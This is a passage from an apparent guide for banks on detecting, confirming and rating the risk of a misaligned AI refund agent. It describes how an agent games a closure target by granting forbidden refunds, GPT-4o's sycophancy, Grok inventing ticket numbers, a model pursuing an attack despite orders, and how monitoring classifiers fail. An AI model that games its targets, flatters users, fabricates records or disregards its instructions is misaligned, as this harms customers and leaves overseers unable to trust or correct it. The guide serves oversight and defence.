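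The bank can only write such queries for rules it has thought of and facts that its systems record. A query can't show whether the reason the agent entered in the file is true, because that depends on the conversation. A query of payments also misses wrongful refusals, since a refusal leaves no payment to check. Rao and colleagues found that logs spread over several systems are hard to combine, and the bank may well keep its payments, conversations and retrieved documents in three different places. It should give each session one number that appears in all three, and record which versions of the model, instructions and policy were in use.

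### Reading a random sample

Someone has to read sessions to find violations that no query covers. The reader needs the customer's payment history and the policy as well as the conversation, because the message can look fine even when the refund is forbidden.

If a share *p* of sessions contains a forbidden payment, a random sample of *n* sessions contains at least one such session with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If that share is 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including one. To raise the chance to 95%, the bank would have to read about 2,995 sessions. At five minutes each, that would take about 250 hours a month.

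That assumes the reader recognises every case. A reader who spots only 80% of them would need about 3,744 sessions for the same chance of finding one. Measuring the rate is harder than finding a case. A sample of 2,995 sessions would contain three cases on average, and finding three would be compatible with anything from about 20 to 290 forbidden payments a month.

The bank can avoid most of this work by sampling only the kinds of session where forbidden payments occur. They all occur in the 20,000 sessions that ended in a refund, so the rate there is 0.5% and a sample of 598 is enough. If they occur only when a customer who has already had a goodwill refund asks to speak to a person, and there are 2,000 such sessions a month, the rate is 5% and the bank needs to read only 59.

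But this approach finds only the problem the bank already suspects. Participants at NIST's workshops warned of the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to get. A team that read only sessions with refunds would never see a valid claim refused, or a customer falsely told that a manager would phone. The bank should therefore also read some sessions drawn from the whole 100,000, even though most will be uneventful.

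### Repeating fixed tests

If the bank reruns a fixed set of test disputes after every change, any difference in the results must come from the system or from chance. In live traffic, a rise in refunds might only mean that more customers have good claims.

These tests cannot find new kinds of dispute, because nobody has added them to the set. They can also miss problems in the documents the agent reads. FINOS warns that poorly kept document stores can give a model outdated or incorrect information, which it then uses without checking. If the bank runs its tests on a clean copy of the policy library, it won't notice that someone has uploaded an old leaflet to the live one. The test system should read the same documents as the live agent.

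The NIST report leaves open how often to run the tests. Participants asked whether time, events or both should set the schedule. The bank needs to test both after each change and at regular intervals. Testing after each change gives the quickest warning about changes the bank makes, but a supplier may alter the model without telling anyone. If a problem causes 100 forbidden payments a month and begins just after a test, it could produce 100 payments before the next test if tests are monthly, about 23 if they are weekly, and three or four if they are daily. These figures assume that the tests catch the problem at the first attempt, which a small set of tests may not do.

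### Automated classifiers and false alarms

An automated classifier reads every session and flags those that seem to break a rule. It is often another language model, given written instructions and some examples. This method takes more work than the others, since people must define what counts as a violation, check the classifier's answers and investigate the sessions it flags, but it covers sessions that no employee would have time to read.

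Suppose the bank's classifier catches 90% of forbidden payments and wrongly flags 1% of normal sessions. In a month, it flags 90 of the 100 real cases and 999 of the 99,900 normal sessions. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are real, or about 8%. Most alarms are false because there are so many more normal sessions than real cases.

Even when 11 out of 12 alarms are false, checking them is far more efficient than reading sessions at random. At five minutes each, checking the 1,089 alarms takes about 91 hours and uncovers 90 forbidden payments. Reading 2,995 random sessions takes 250 hours and uncovers about three. However, employees who have dismissed 20 false alarms in a row may dismiss the next one without reading it properly.

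The bank can raise the share of alarms that are real by running the classifier only on sessions where forbidden payments can occur. The figures below assume that the classifier's accuracy stays the same and that these sessions include all 100 cases.

| Sessions covered | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| The 20,000 with a refund | 90 | 199 | 31% |
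| The 2,000 where a customer with an earlier goodwill refund asks for a person | 90 | 19 | 83% |

The 90% figure is hard to establish because the bank would need a large set of sessions that people have already marked correctly. Rao and colleagues note that such labels are often late, expensive or missing for systems in use. Randomly checking unflagged sessions is impractical because only ten forbidden payments remain among nearly 99,000 of them. The bank would have to read about 29,600 sessions for a 95% chance of finding one. It can instead run the classifier on test sessions with known violations, but the result applies only to violations like those in the test.

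Classifiers may also disagree about what counts as a violation. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), two models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the same transcripts of another model's behaviour in tests. They disagreed most about whether that model had put the user's wishes above the operator's instructions, for example by skipping an approval step. On one set of transcripts, Opus 5 never gave a score above 4 for this fault, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave 5 or more 17 times. Opus 5 judged the behaviour admirable in most of those 17 transcripts.

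This resembles the refund agent's flaw, which is breaking the bank's rule to please a customer. One automated judge might classify such a refund as kind, while another classifies it as a breach of policy. Their disagreement doesn't show which is right, and adding a third model wouldn't settle it. The bank has to give the classifier the rule (no second goodwill refund within 12 months) instead of asking whether the agent behaved well. It then has to compare the classifier's answers with those of people who know the policy.

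### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, shows how several of these sources can conflict. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

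Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not been looking for sycophancy in particular, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the evaluations it used to approve a release measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' concerns, and later described this as the wrong decision.

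The A/B test was especially unlikely to reveal the fault. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test also relied on such ratings, along with users' preferences between answers and their patterns of use. A model that had learned to please people in the moment would naturally do well on that test. The bank would make the same mistake if it trained its agent on conversations that closed without staff and then used the closure rate to check the result.

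In the two days after release, OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. The company does not explain how much each signal contributed. Late on Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

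OpenAI published two accounts of the case. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, of 2 May, it said that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial when tested separately. Together, they may have weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and no outside researcher has confirmed the explanation in either account.

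The promised changes also differ. In the first account, OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, revise its training and standing instructions, let more users test models before release, and offer people more control over ChatGPT's personality. In the second, OpenAI concentrated on how it approves a release:

- It would treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only a tester's judgement and the A/B results were good.
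- It would add evaluations for sycophancy and give hands-on testing more weight.
- It would sometimes offer a trial phase to users who chose to take part.
- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

The last change matters to companies that build on a supplier's model, because they can rerun their own tests only if they know something has changed. The case also supports taking vague staff reports seriously, though it doesn't prove that testers' feelings are generally reliable, since nobody has counted the launches that testers doubted and that turned out well. A sensible response to such a report is to look for a way to measure the concern. For example, OpenAI could have compared how often the new and old models agreed with users who were plainly wrong.

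### How often misalignment occurs in real use

The bank's 0.1% rate is invented, and it is hard to derive a real one from published studies. The studies count different things, and most have no data on sessions in which nothing went wrong.

*Wink* (2026), a study of coding agents, is an exception. It used classifiers based on language models to check records of 42,920 real user sessions, and found some kind of misbehaviour in about 29%. It later used the same classifiers on a tenth of each day's traffic, about 8,000 sessions. The most common problems were failures to follow instructions and failed tool calls. A failed tool call may be an ordinary malfunction, so the 29% is not a rate of misalignment. Departures from the user's instructions were less common with Claude Opus 4.5 than with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but failed tool calls and endless loops were more common. A single total would have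 hidden the drop in departures from instructions, which is the change most relevant to misalignment. The classifiers used real complaints as examples, so they may be better at finding faults that users notice.

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research institute, looked for publicly reported cases of scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, the researchers collected posts on X that mentioned AI together with words for scheming, shock or alarm, and that contained an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant posts, and a more capable one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the evidence in the rest from 0 to 9. A score of 5 meant clear evidence of behaviour that looked misaligned or covert, with an innocent explanation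 less plausible. The researchers then merged reports of the same event.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

The researchers call the 698 incidents "scheming-related", a term that includes misalignment without any concealment, so not all of them are cases of scheming. Most of the evidence is moderate, as 516 incidents scored exactly 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9. Some incidents would still worry a bank. One user reported that for months Grok, xAI's chatbot, had invented review queues, ticket numbers and waiting times for a process that did not exist. An AI agent handling refunds could do the same to a customer who asks about a claim.

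Two experts rated 52 posts to check the scoring. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, they agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their combined scores at 0.77. This is respectable, but it does not mean that the model was better than the experts, because combined scores usually contain less individual error than one person's and are therefore easier to match. The researchers also chose this model as the best of nine on the same 52 posts, so its agreement on new posts might be lower.

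Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7, and posts that combined a mention of AI with a negative reaction rose by a factor of 1.3. Growth in general discussion of AI therefore doesn't explain the whole increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the increase could come from wider use of agents, a greater readiness to post good evidence, or worse behaviour by the models. They can't separate these explanations because they don't know how many sessions took place.

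Later figures make a steady rise less likely. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, gives a count of more than 300 incidents for July 2026, nearly double the June figure. The count comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, a UK government-funded project. According to Eastern Eye, the project uses the same kind of definition. If the counts are comparable, June's total must have been well below the 319 incidents recorded in the month to 12 March. Monthly totals may depend heavily on which products are new and what people are posting about.

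The sample is also skewed towards certain users and faults. People on X are more likely than the general public to work in technology, and many employees cannot publish their company's conversations. A case enters the sample only if someone notices the behaviour, finds it striking and wants to share it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that the true number is almost certainly higher. The undercount is even larger for misalignment in the broad sense, because they told the classifier to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors and score them low. For example, a customer who received an undeserved refund would probably not post about it, and the classifier might score such a post too low to be included.

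News reports produce a different selection of cases. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) found 378 cases of a misaligned system performing a work task, in 179 incidents and 790 news reports. It counted a system as misaligned if it showed traits that workers would not have wanted for that task, such as being too imaginative. Workers' preferences may differ from the deployer's objective. Bank staff, for example, might prefer a generous refund agent because it spares them arguments with customers. News coverage also favours serious or unusual harm, so a wrong £60 payment is unlikely to be reported.

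The bank should not put any of these figures into its own risk estimate, because it can learn how often its agent goes wrong only from its own logs and samples. It can use the reported cases to decide what to look for, and it can test its agent for invented ticket numbers.

### Confirming a suspected case

If a reviewer finds a second goodwill refund, the bank should save the model version and the agent's inputs before changing anything. The inputs are the conversation, the instructions, the retrieved documents, the saved notes and the payment system's replies. Without these records, the bank may be unable to recreate the situation later.

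The bank can check some explanations just by looking at the records. The payment system may have failed to return the customer's history, so the agent could not have known about the earlier refund. The policy may have been too long to fit in the model's input, so the passage on goodwill refunds was left out. An employee may have been using the agent for a purpose the bank never approved. Or the customer may have committed fraud by lying about something the agent could not check, in which case the agent applied the policy correctly to false facts.

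If none of these explains the payment, the bank can replay the session on a copy of the payment system, but one replay is not enough. Even ten replays without the forbidden payment don't rule out a problem with the agent. If the agent makes the payment in 20% of replays, a set of ten will contain no such payment about one time in nine. The original payment also remains in the ledger, whatever the replays show.

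The next step is to change one condition at a time. Suppose the agent makes the payment in 20 of 50 unchanged replays, but in only 2 of 50 when the customer no longer asks to speak to a person. So large a difference would very rarely occur by chance, so the request almost certainly affects the agent's decision. The bank can then restore the request and change something else. If the payments stop when the bank gives the agent the full goodwill rule, the likely cause is missing information. If they stop when the bank removes a suspicious attachment, it should investigate a possible attack. If they stop only with the previous version of the model, the update is the likely cause.

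Changing one condition at a time can miss a problem caused by a combination of conditions. OpenAI had tested the parts of its GPT-4o update separately and found nothing wrong with any of them. If no single change stops the payments, the bank should try changing two conditions at once, such as the closure target and the new model.

Järviniemi and colleagues used this method to investigate an attack that Mythos 5 attempted during a UK AISI exercise. They took a summary of the model's work just before a key step, changed the information in it, and let the model continue with simulated tools without internet access. In separate runs, they asked it directly about the person it was targeting. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the person was real and had no connection to the exercise. The model still continued the attack in every run they observed, so a lack of information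 is a poor explanation for what it did. When they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs, although they note that such an order would normally be in the instructions and not in a summary.

The bank can run an equivalent test on the refund agent by resuming the session just before the payment and asking, in a separate copy of the session, whether this customer may have another goodwill refund. If the agent answers "no" and still pays when the resumed session continues, the bank has good evidence that the agent could apply the rule, but not proof that it had the rule in mind when it made the original payment. The agent may also recognise the replay as a simulation, which is why Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of their study.

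As with Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 attack, the share of replays that go wrong is not the failure rate in normal use. To find out how many customers are affected, the bank has to search its past sessions for the conditions that triggered the payment. If the trigger was a customer with an earlier goodwill refund asking to speak to a person, the bank can list every such session since launch and check each one against the ledger.

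## Rating the risk and entering it in the risk register

Once the bank has confirmed and counted the forbidden payments, it has to decide how serious the risk is and who is responsible for it, and record both decisions in its risk register. Since "misalignment" alone names at most a cause, the entry should also state the event and the consequence: "Because the bank judges the agent by the disputes it closes without staff, the agent may grant refunds that the policy forbids, and the bank would then lose money and treat customers with the same claim unequally."

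The event needs a clear definition, or the count will depend on who is counting. One reviewer might sympathise with a customer who missed the deadline by a day and leave out that refund, while another would include it. The bank should count every refund that the policy forbids. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, takes a similar approach in a framework it issued to its examiners on 4 November 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), which uses the US government's new name for AI, examiners may treat activity outside a system's approved purpose as a control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable".

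### What makes a failure severe

Severity depends more on what the bank lets the model do than on how advanced the model is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists factors that examiners may consider, including the consequences of an action, whether the bank can reverse it, and the system's autonomy and permissions. For the refund agent, scale and how quickly the bank detects a problem also matter.

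An agent's permissions limit how much harm it can do. Mayer Brown suggests that a bank's contract might let a customer service agent answer account questions and book appointments but forbid it to waive fees or issue refunds. Such an agent could still mislead customers, but it could not pay them by mistake. The bank should base its rating on the permissions that its software enforces. A written rule that the agent may pay only the customer's own account doesn't lower the rating if the payment system accepts any account number.

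Autonomy is how far the agent can go before a person has a real chance to stop it. Suppose the bank requires an employee to approve every refund. The agent grants about 667 a day, so one employee has about 43 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. Greenberg Traurig reports that the OCC warns about high-volume approvals because the reviewer may have too little time to intervene. The bank should rate this agent as almost fully autonomous, even though a person approves each refund.

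Some errors are easier to reverse than others. The bank can ask a customer to return £60, but the customer may have done nothing wrong, and asking may cost more than the refund. A false reason in a customer's file is harder to undo if other staff have already relied on it. If the agent discloses private information, the bank cannot take it back.

An employee who misreads the refund policy affects only the disputes that employee handles, but the agent may make the same mistake with every customer in the same position. The loss grows until somebody notices, which may take time because, as National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* points out, an agent can make unauthorised transactions without a break-in or an outage.

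The OCC also gives four illustrative tiers, from Tier 4 for the lowest risk to Tier 1 for the most critical. The refund agent's tier is debatable. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes Tier 1 as covering systems that have significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances, which fits the agent well. In Greenberg Traurig's summary, Tier 1 requires a high impact. A single £60 refund would not meet that test, but a few thousand wrong ones might, so the bank has to estimate how many refunds could go wrong at once.

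### Scattered errors and a faulty update

The figures that follow are illustrative. Suppose the payment system now blocks second goodwill refunds, which had been running at 100 a month. The errors that remain are scattered, such as a misread date or a receipt for the wrong fee. They affect 0.2% of the 20,000 monthly refunds:

20,000 × 0.002 × £60 = £2,400 a month

Now suppose the supplier updates the model, and the new version applies the policy so badly that every refund it grants is wrong. The bank needs a day to notice and another to confirm the cause and stop the agent. In two days the agent makes about 1,333 refunds:

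1,333 × £60 ≈ £80,000

If the chance of such an update is 5% in any month, the risk adds £4,000 to the expected monthly loss, for a total of £6,400. No actual month would match that average, because the bank would lose about £2,400 in 19 months out of 20 and about £82,000 in the other. Over a year, the chance of at least one faulty update is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%.

The bank's daily payment limit of £60,000 would not prevent this loss, because the agent normally pays out £40,000 a day. If it makes the usual number of refunds, its daily total looks normal even if every refund is wrong. If the new version also paid out more than usual, the limit would cap the loss at £120,000 over the two days.

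Two days may be optimistic, since OpenAI took about five days from when it began releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o to restore the earlier version everywhere. The table shows how much the time to stop the agent matters.

| Time until the bank stops the agent | Loss from one faulty update | Added to the expected monthly loss, at a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | £10,000 | £500 |
| 1 day | £40,000 | £2,000 |
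| 2 days | £80,000 | £4,000 |
| 5 days | £200,000 | £10,000 |
| 30 days | £1,200,000 | £60,000 |

These sums leave out the work of correcting the accounts and the valid claims that a faulty version might refuse. They also count the whole £60 as lost, although some customers may have been owed a smaller refund.

### Why a quiet year proves little

A year without a faulty update is not enough evidence for a bank to put the chance of one near zero. The formula used earlier for clean tests also applies to clean months. After 12 months without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the monthly chance is 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or 22%. At that rate, the expected loss from faulty updates would be almost £18,000 a month. The bank would need 59 clean months, nearly five years, to bring the bound down to 5%.

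Over five years the supplier would probably replace the model several times. Months without an incident under an old model, like tests that found no problems, are weak evidence about a new one. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports a related OCC warning that validating a system once may not be enough when model updates, prompts or a third party's changes can alter its behaviour.

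The record of scattered errors is no better a guide, because those errors are roughly independent. With 20,000 refunds and an error rate of 0.2%, the monthly number has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of about 6. Nearly every month would have between 27 and 53 errors, and an analyst who extrapolated from them would conclude that even 100 was practically impossible. A faulty update causes 1,333 errors because they all share one cause, and years of data about small, separate mistakes contain almost no information about that event.

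It makes more sense to estimate the chance of failure per update than per month. If the supplier changes the model six times a year and one change in ten would cause a failure like this, the monthly chance is 5%. The bank can check the number of updates with the supplier, but its evidence for the failure rate is inconclusive, consisting of its own test results from past updates and reports from other companies. It should therefore record a range with its reasons. For instance, a monthly chance of 2% to 15% gives an expected loss of £1,600 to £12,000 a month from faulty updates. Each failure would still lose the bank £80,000, so its worst-case estimate depends less on the estimated chance of failure.

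### The refund agent's entry

The bank can put both kinds of failure in one entry, provided it rates them separately. For example, it could score the likelihood in any month from 1 (below 1%) to 5 (above 90%) and the impact from 1 (below £10,000) to 5 (above £1 million), then multiply the two scores. A likelihood of 2 means 1% to 10%, and an impact of 3 means £50,000 to £250,000.

| Field | Scattered errors | Faulty update |
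|---|---|---|
| Cause | The closure target, and evidence that the agent misjudges | A change to the supplier's model |
| Event | The agent grants some refunds that the policy forbids | Every refund is wrong until the bank stops the agent |
| Consequence | Money paid against policy, unequal treatment of customers | The same, with about 1,333 cases to correct |
| What the system knew | Unknown | Unknown |
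| Owner | Head of customer operations | Head of customer operations |
| Inherent rating | £8,400 a month; 5 × 1 = 5 | £1.2 million, if nobody notices for a month; 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Controls in place | Block on second goodwill refunds | Daily run of fixed tests, and a switch that stops the agent |
| Residual rating | £2,400 a month; 5 × 1 = 5 | £80,000; 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Indicators | Forbidden refunds found by nightly checks and samples; decisions that staff overturn | Failed tests; model version in use; average refund per dispute |
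| Review triggers | More than 60 forbidden refunds in a month; any false reason in a customer's file | Any failed test; any change to the model, instructions, tools, policy or limits |

The limit of 60 is about three standard deviations above the usual 40, so chance alone would rarely trigger a review. The owner should also review the entry every six months, in case the triggers have stopped working. The head of customer operations is a sensible owner because they can change the closure target. The supplier manager can press for notice of updates but has no power over how the bank uses the agent.

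The scores are much less informative than the sums of money beside them. The block on second goodwill refunds removed 71% of the loss from scattered errors, but the score stayed at 5 because the losses before and after the block both fall in the lowest impact band. The residual scores are 5 for scattered errors and 6 for a faulty update, so a manager who saw only the scores would probably treat the two risks as equally urgent, even though one faulty update costs as much as 33 months of scattered errors.

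The bank then compares the residual risk with its risk appetite. Model developers often set thresholds by what a model can do, but a deployer can usually state its appetite in money or in customers affected. Suppose this bank accepts an expected loss of up to £5,000 a month and a single loss of up to £50,000. With the faulty update included, the risk exceeds both limits. If the bank had counted only the scattered errors, it would have recorded £2,400 and judged the risk acceptable. Stopping a faulty version within one day instead of two would reduce the expected monthly loss to £4,400 and the single loss to £40,000, both within the bank's limits.

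### One entry or several

A bank can keep a standalone entry for AI or record the agent's risks under its existing headings. If it uses existing headings, wrong payments would go under operational risk, poor test results under model risk, hidden instructions in customers' letters under cyber risk, and the supplier's updates under third-party risk.

Many organisations record AI both as a standalone risk and within other entries. In a 2025 survey of 225 senior risk and assurance leaders by Gartner, a research and advisory company, 54% said their organisations did this, according to Help Net Security's *Companies going all in on AI could see their strategy backfire*. The share that recorded AI only as a standalone risk fell from 36% in 2024 to 23% in 2025. The survey covered AI risk as a whole, so it doesn't show where these organisations would record misalignment. It also doesn't show whether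 the most common arrangement is a good one.

The case for spreading the risk over existing entries is that their owners already have staff, budgets and the authority to act. The security team knows how to screen uploaded files, and a new AI risk manager might have to ask it to do so anyway. A standalone entry can also become too broad to rate. If it covers leaks, outages, vendor lock-in and forbidden refunds, the bank can learn little about any of them from a single score.

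The OCC favours this approach. It tells examiners not to treat AI as a "separate and distinct risk category" and does not require banks to set a separate risk appetite for it. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* explains that banks should instead include AI risks in their existing frameworks for operational, compliance, credit, model, cyber, privacy and third-party risk.

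The strongest argument for a standalone entry is that separate owners may miss a shared cause. Suppose the bank runs three agents, for refunds, card limits and mortgage complaints, and each has a 5% monthly chance of a faulty update that costs £80,000. If the failures were independent, all three agents would fail in the same month about once in 8,000 months. But if the agents use the same model and one update breaks them all, the bank has a 5% chance each month of losing £240,000. The expected loss is £12,000 a month either way, so three separate entries would give the right average but wouldn't show the risk of losing £240,000 in one month.

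An organisation that enters a risk under more than one category may count the same loss twice. If the refund agent's £6,400 appears under both operational risk and AI, the bank's total will be £6,400 too high. One entry should hold the figures, and the others should refer to it.

For most deployers, it is best to put each agent's main entry under operational risk, with links to the cyber, model and supplier entries. A short standalone entry can then list every agent that depends on the same model, with a rating that covers only the losses they could cause together. This is compatible with the OCC's position, which does not forbid a bank to keep an overview. To list agents this way, the bank needs an inventory of which model each one uses.

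### Singapore's guidelines

MAS, the regulator behind the MindForge toolkit, has made the inventory one of its main expectations. It issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert. The inventory should describe the systems and models in use, including their approved uses, training data and the people accountable for them, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. The draft of November 2025 went further, and Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* lists its fields for a system's dependencies, validation status and risk rating, among others. The bank would be able to see from the dependencies field which of its agents share a model.

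Firms must also assess how material each risk is. In its draft guidelines, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (2025) proposed to base this on impact, complexity and how much the firm relies on the system. The Straits Times reports that assessments under the final guidelines consider factors such as the consequences of poor performance and the autonomy that the firm has granted. Where poor performance is unlikely to do material harm, as in proofreading emails or summarising internal meetings, basic policies such as a ban on entering client information are enough. The refund agent would need more, because it moves customers' money without waiting for staff.

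The board and senior management are responsible for oversight, including setting a clear risk appetite. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that they do not have to set up a special AI committee if existing structures are adequate. A firm also stays accountable for AI that a third party develops or runs. Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* adds that the firm should get adequate assurance from the supplier, check that the system suits its intended use, and add its own controls where the assurance falls short. If the firm still can't bring the risk within its appetite, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. A bank that needs nine months to change supplier, for example, would have to limit or suspend the service until it could replace it.

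The guidelines take effect in two phases:

| Date | Sections | What firms should have in place |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2027 | 3 and 4 | Oversight by the board and senior management, identification of AI uses, the inventory and materiality assessments |
| 7 October 2028 | 5 and 6 | Controls across the AI lifecycle, including third-party AI, and the necessary skills and technology |

The draft had proposed a single transition period of 12 months. Under the longer timetable, a firm may have to rate its agents a year before MAS expects the full set of controls. A firm that finds a serious risk in 2027 would be unwise to wait for the second date, particularly because it must set its risk appetite in the first phase. MAS also plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents, so firms will build their inventories before they know what that guidance contains.

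### US guidance on model risk

US regulators' guidance on model risk for banks does not cover the refund agent. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the current version jointly on 17 April 2026, replacing guidance that dated from 2011. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that generative AI and agentic AI are "not within the scope of this guidance" because they are new and changing quickly. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it sets no enforceable standards.

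The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. It would therefore probably cover a conventional program that estimates the chance that a refund claim is fraudulent. It would not cover the agent that reads the estimate and decides whether to pay, or a fixed rule that rejects payments above £150. A bank that relied on the guidance alone could validate the fraud estimate thoroughly without examining the payment decision.

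Banks still have to manage the agent despite the exclusion. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* quotes a footnote from the agencies saying that a bank's own risk management should guide its controls for tools outside the guidance. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for not complying with the guidance, but Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor warns that weak management of model risk can still lead to findings of unsafe practice or violations of law.

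The OCC's framework of November 2026 covers generative AI and agents, though it too creates no new requirements. It sets out what examiners may consider, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. It applies only to the institutions that the OCC supervises, which are national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks. The joint guidance from April leaves out agents, and the OCC's framework does not fill that gap for banks supervised by the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. All three agencies have nevertheless asked banks what limits they place on AI systems, how they monitor and approve the systems' actions, and how they can shut down autonomous ones, according to a Reuters report published in Khaleej Times as *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

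## Reducing, transferring or refusing the risk

The refund agent's residual risk is above both of the bank's limits. Its expected loss is £6,400 a month, against a limit of £5,000, and the loss from one faulty update is £80,000, against a limit of £50,000. The bank can reduce the risk, pay an insurer to carry part of the loss, or stop using the agent for this work. Correcting the agent's target makes forbidden payments less likely, narrower permissions reduce the loss from each failure, and approval, monitoring and a means of stopping the agent make failures shorter. The costs below are illustrative, like the bank's other figures.

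### Correcting the target

The closure target probably caused the second goodwill refunds, so the bank should address it first. The bank could judge the agent by the share of disputes the agent decides correctly, which reviewers would estimate from a random sample. Deleting the old target from the agent's instructions may not be enough. If staff chose the wording because it gave the best closure rate, it will still favour closure, and they will need to choose it again using the new measure.

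The new measure also has faults. Reviewers have to sample refusals as well as refunds, and the result is much noisier than the closure rate. With 200 reviewed disputes a month and an accuracy of about 97%, chance alone can move the result by three percentage points from one month to the next. Managers who want a quick answer will be tempted to go back to the closure rate, which they can check on the dashboard every morning.

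A better target also won't fix deviations that have other causes. The six patterns in RI-14, FINOS's entry on misalignment, need different fixes. If a caveat drops out because the documents are too long, the bank can give the agent only the relevant clause. If the policy doesn't answer the question and the model supplies its own answer, the agent should hand the case to a person. The bank should narrow the system's scope if it gives advice outside its licence, and screen customers' letters for hidden instructions.

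Even a well-written objective leaves some risk. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published its final guidance on AI on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes it as 12 voluntary practices, four on governance and eight on managing AI throughout its life. The June draft had suggested adapting personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the final version drops this and warns that agents may interpret goals "in unexpected ways". The change makes sense for the refund agent, because an employee with a closure target would normally understand that the refund policy still applied, but the bank can't assume that its agent will resolve the conflict the same way.

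### Limiting the cost of a failure

The FSB's draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) recommends "least privilege", giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. For example, the refund agent's payment tool should be able to pay only the account that paid the fee. DIGIT reports a case from the final guidance in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. Although this was manipulation rather than misalignment, withholding a permission prevents the action in either case.

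For agents that handle money, the FSB draft suggests requiring approval by one or two people for transactions above a certain value. This would do little to prevent the refund agent's £80,000 failure, because it consists of about 1,333 payments averaging £60, and few of them would reach any sensible threshold. The bank also needs a limit on the number of payments.

Suppose the agent may make no more than 200 automatic refunds a day, and staff decide the rest. In a two-day failure it can make at most 400 refunds, which cost about £24,000 at the £60 average. The expected monthly loss falls to £3,600, so both figures are within the bank's limits. But a faulty version might also pay more per refund. At the maximum of £150 each, 400 refunds would cost £60,000, so the bank should also lower its daily payment limit from £60,000 to £12,000.

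The cap costs about £35,000 a month in staff time and reduces the expected loss from faulty updates by £2,800. The agent normally grants about 667 refunds a day, so the cap leaves 467 for staff. At six minutes each, these take 47 hours a day, which is full-time work for six people, paid at £25 an hour. If the bank had enough staff for only 300 refunds a day, the queue would grow by 167 a day to about 5,000 after a month, and the bank would break its promise to settle claims within one working day.

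A temporary cap is much better value. If the supplier changes the model six times a year and the cap applies for three days after each change, it costs £21,000 a year, or £1,750 a month. If the bank has enough staff to handle 300 refunds a day, 500 claims would be waiting at the end of the three days, and the team could clear them in less than two more days. But a temporary cap works only if the bank knows when the model changes.

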